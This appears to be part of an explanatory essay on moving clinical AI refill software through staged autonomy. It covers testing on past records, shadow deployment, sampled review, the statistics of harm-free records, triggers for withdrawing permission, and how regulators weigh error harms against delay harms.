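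Tests on past records come first because they are cheap and can't hurt anyone. The clinic could run the refill software on 5,000 old requests and compare its drafts with answers that clinicians have checked. The comparison would reveal misread doses, unstable answers and poor results for particular groups of patients. The clinic should use its own records. In Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, a researcher named Bergman warns that a vendor's good results may not hold for a hospital's own patients, citing the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool that predicts a dangerous reaction to infection.

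Past records are a much better test of a fixed workflow than of an open-ended agent, because the workflow always reads the same fields. An agent might ask the patient a new question or order a test that nobody ordered at the time, and the record won't contain the answer or the result. Testing on past records also leaves out the people who will use the software. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues criticize current benchmarks for not assessing whether users trust a system to the right degree, or how well it fits into clinical work.

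Shadow deployment, the next stage, runs the software on live requests without affecting care. It can expose problems that don't appear in a completed record, such as a blood result that arrives two days after the request. But when the software and the staff disagree, independent clinicians have to judge who was right. Shadow deployment also can't show how doctors or patients respond to the output. It is hard to use for software that interviews patients, because someone has to ask them its questions.

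When a doctor approves every output, the clinic can see how doctors use the drafts and how long review takes. But the approved orders are a poor measure of the software, because doctors have corrected some drafts and missed mistakes in others. The clinic should therefore keep the original drafts and have a second clinician check a random sample against the full chart, without knowing what the first doctor decided. It could also plant some wrong drafts, provided that code stops them from reaching the pharmacy. If doctors caught 35 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 56 and 81 percent.

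Sampled review is the first stage in which the software acts alone for most patients. The pharmacy receives the orders immediately, and reviewers check a random share of them afterward. They can spot common errors or a gradual decline in performance but will often miss rare errors. If 10 of 10,000 renewals are dangerous, a 5 percent sample has a 40 percent chance of including at least one.

In the last stage, the software acts alone within limits, such as a list of drugs and a maximum supply, and nobody routinely reviews its decisions. The clinic has to watch outcomes instead, including emergency visits, later blood tests, complaints and questions from pharmacists. These can reveal harm that no reviewer would find in a chart, such as a fall at home after a wrong dose. But some patients on blood pressure drugs would fall anyway, so the clinic needs a comparison group. Before ending routine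 approval, it could create one by randomly assigning some eligible requests to a doctor and letting the software renew the rest.

### How many cases are enough?

A record without harm proves little, as a short calculation shows. If the software harms a share *p* of patients, the chance of treating *n* patients in a row without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is approximately 3/*n*. Statisticians call that value the 95 percent upper limit, because software with a higher rate of harm would have harmed at least one patient in more than 95 percent of tests on *n* patients.

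| Cases without a harmful error | 95% upper limit | Harms per 10,000 renewals at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Utah requires 250 reviewed prescriptions in each drug group. Even if none of them caused harm, that wouldn't rule out harm to one patient in 100, though the true rate may be far lower, or even zero. That rate might be acceptable for an acne cream that irritates the skin, but not for a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding.

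One harmful error in 250 cases raises the limit from 1.2 to about 1.9 percent. The clinic would then need about 4,700 cases, instead of 3,000, to bring the limit down to 0.1 percent.

### Why a clean record can mislead

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tested cases are representative and independent, and that reviewers notice every harmful error. Pilot studies seldom meet all of these conditions.

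Pilots usually begin with stable patients, which is sensible but biases the result. Suppose the software makes dangerous mistakes only with patients who have just left the hospital, and harms 2 percent of them. A pilot that excludes these patients will record no harm, however long it runs. If they make up a tenth of ordinary renewal requests, opening the service to everyone would harm 20 patients per 10,000 renewals.

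Even a representative sample may contain few patients from a vulnerable group. If 3,000 clean cases include 120 people with kidney disease, the limit for that group alone is 2.5 percent.

Cases from the same clinic also resemble one another because they share staff, record systems and local habits. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per clinic and *ρ* measures how alike those cases are, with 0 meaning independent and 1 identical. With 100 cases from each of 30 clinics and a *ρ* of only 0.02, the 3,000 cases provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones, so the upper limit rises from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. Running 250 cases twelve times wouldn't replace 3,000 separate cases, since it tests consistency on the same 250 patients.

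The limit also rises if reviewers miss some of the harm. If they notice only a share *d* of harmful errors, it becomes 3/(*nd*). If they notice 30 percent, this and the similarity between cases would together raise the limit for the 3,000 cases to about 1 percent, the same as for 300 ideal cases.

Some errors, such as missing a dose change that nobody wrote down, leave no trace in the chart. To find them, the clinic would have to phone a sample of patients and ask what they are taking.

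The patients may change too. A convenient renewal service could attract people who used to visit a doctor, including some whose illness is getting worse. The software would then handle harder cases than it did in the pilot.

### When to take permission back

A new version of the underlying model may fail on cases that the old version handled correctly, so the clinic can't simply combine the two versions' results. If it processes 5,000 renewals between updates and reviews 5 percent of them, it checks only 250 cases per version, and the upper limit on each version's error rate, taken alone, would never fall below 1.2 percent. The older results are still some help if both versions give the same answers on several thousand stored requests, but the new version should return to shadow deployment and full approval before it acts alone.

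Xu and colleagues list other triggers for suspending, retesting or retiring a system, including declining performance, poor results in a subgroup, repeated overrides by clinicians, safety events and new guidelines. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* adds unexpected actions by an agent, even correct ones, because a clinician who doesn't know what an agent may do can't supervise it reliably. A clinic might turn these triggers into rules for its refill software.

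| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Test on past records, then shadow deployment, then approval of every output |
| The clinic adds a drug or a group of patients | Start with past records for the addition and leave other permissions unchanged |
| Doctors override more drafts, or results worsen for one group | Approval of every affected output |
| The software may have caused a serious injury | Stop automatic renewals immediately and investigate |
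| An agent takes an action its supervisors didn't expect | Approval of every output until they understand why |
| A guideline changes | Update the rules and retest on past records |

The clinic needs a numerical threshold to detect gradual decline. If reviewers check 500 renewals a month and normally find five errors, the clinic might restore full approval whenever they find ten or more. Even if the error rate hadn't changed, chance would trigger this alarm in about 3 percent of months, or about once every two and a half years. If the error rate doubled, the alarm would go off in only about 54 percent of months, so the clinic could easily miss the problem for a month or two. A lower threshold would detect the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

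Scheduled checks can find problems that alarms miss. According to TechTarget, the AMA wants comprehensive annual evaluations of AI tools that review clinical decisions, as well as audits of the tools after major changes.

The clinic also needs enough doctors to take the work back. At two minutes per draft, a service that handles 10,000 renewals a month would suddenly need roughly two full-time doctors. If the clinic has already given those doctors other work, its managers will be reluctant to withdraw the software's permission even when the evidence justifies it.

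### How far real systems have progressed

Utah's Doctronic pilot has the clearest public plan for moving a clinical LLM through such stages, but by late October 2026 the state had documented only the stage in which a physician approves every prescription renewal. Google's AMIE has progressed from simulated consultations with actors to real ones with 100 patients, but a physician watched every conversation.

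Some hospitals already let AI talk to patients without reporting that they expanded its autonomy in stages. Healthmonix's *Beneath the Waterline*, a vendor's blog post, describes AI-led phone calls that help patients at UC San Diego prepare for a colonoscopy. The service began in December 2025 and had completed more than 4,000 calls by May. The share of patients who missed their appointments fell from 10–15 percent to about 6 percent.

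The post reports attendance and patient satisfaction, not harmful advice, so its call count can't be used to estimate an upper limit on the rate of harm. If reviewers had checked 4,000 representative calls and found no harm, that limit would be below 0.1 percent. Preparing patients for a colonoscopy is also a narrower task than deciding on treatment. For both reasons, the number of completed calls is weak evidence for giving the same software a larger role.

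### Weighing errors against delays

A well-measured error rate isn't enough to decide whether a doctor should still approve the software's decisions, because waiting for approval can also harm patients. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 prescription renewals, the software harms 40 patients when it acts alone. A doctor who must approve each renewal prevents 25 of those harms, leaving 15, but another 30 patients are harmed because they run out of tablets while they wait. Requiring approval therefore results in 45 patients harmed, five more than when the software acts alone.

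Approval reduces total harm only if it prevents more harm from errors than it adds through delay. In this example it prevents 25 harms and adds 30, so small changes can reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Software alone | With approval | Less harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 15 + 30 = 45 | Software alone |
| The software makes a quarter more harmful errors | 50 | 19 + 30 = 49 | Approval |
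| Doctors catch 32 of the 40 errors | 40 | 8 + 30 = 38 | Approval |
| Faster review prevents a third of the delay harms | 40 | 15 + 20 = 35 | Approval |
| Tired doctors catch only 15 of the 40 errors | 40 | 25 + 30 = 55 | Software alone |

The clinic could hardly measure such small differences. If it observed 40 harms in 10,000 automatic renewals, the true rate could plausibly be between 29 and 54 per 10,000. At the doctor's original catch rate, approval becomes the better choice above 48, which is within that range. A randomized trial would need about 265,000 renewals in each group to reliably distinguish 40 harms per 10,000 from 45.

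A mixed arrangement could do better than either choice. Suppose the software flags a tenth of the requests for a doctor, and these contain 24 of the 40 harmful errors. At her usual catch rate, the doctor would prevent 15 of them, leaving 25 of the original 40. Only the flagged patients would have to wait, so delay would harm about three people instead of 30, bringing the total to 28. The benefit depends on how well the software flags harmful errors. If its flags were no better than chance, the flagged tenth would contain about four harmful errors, and the total would stay close to 40.

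A short-supply rule like UCSF's could also prevent many of the 30 delay harms without removing the doctor.

### Who bears the harm

Letting software renew prescriptions without approval could reduce total harm while shifting some of it from one group of patients to another. A healthy man who takes one drug and can't get time off work benefits most from automatic renewal, while a woman with kidney disease and a recent hospital stay faces more of the risk from errors. A clinic can limit this shift by letting the software act alone only for patients like him, as long as the clinic's records correctly identify patients like her.

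Regulators may reasonably give more weight to harm that software causes than to harm from delay. A patient who receives the wrong dose didn't meaningfully agree to that risk, and one faulty update can affect thousands of people before anyone notices. Harm from a new system is also harder to estimate than harm from a familiar queue. In the original example, a regulator who weights a harm from error just over 1.2 times as heavily as a harm from delay should prefer approval, even though it leads to more harms in total.

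Regulators also have worse reasons for this preference. An injury from a wrong prescription has an identifiable victim and often leads to a lawsuit, while a stroke after missed tablets may never be traced to the queue. An agency can therefore expect blame for allowing the software and little for delaying it. But if the agency requires approval, it shares responsibility for the delay. The agency would be more honest if it published how much weight it gives to each kind of harm, so that patients and doctors could challenge its weighting.

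The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main US public health insurance programs, leans toward faster adoption. According to National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap*, the agency's nonbinding plan of November 13, 2026 proposes a "better than today" standard for clinical AI. It would start with low-risk uses and rely heavily on monitoring after release. CMS also hopes AI will lower costs, so it has a financial interest in faster adoption.

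The standard rightly counts the failures of ordinary care, but it requires a fair measure of that care. CMS cites the Microsoft study of difficult diagnoses, but the physicians in it worked without their usual resources, so it doesn't show how well doctors do today. An average improvement could also hide worse care for some patients, and CMS acknowledges that AI may perform inconsistently across patient groups.

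Some critics think no performance record would justify more autonomy. *Beyond the Exam* argues that certain clinical decisions must remain under human authority however capable the software is, because passing tests doesn't make it accountable for harm. For routine refills, a named medical director and an insurer could provide much of that accountability. The argument is stronger for a decision such as ending life support, where a family may want a person to answer for the choice even if software would have made the same one.
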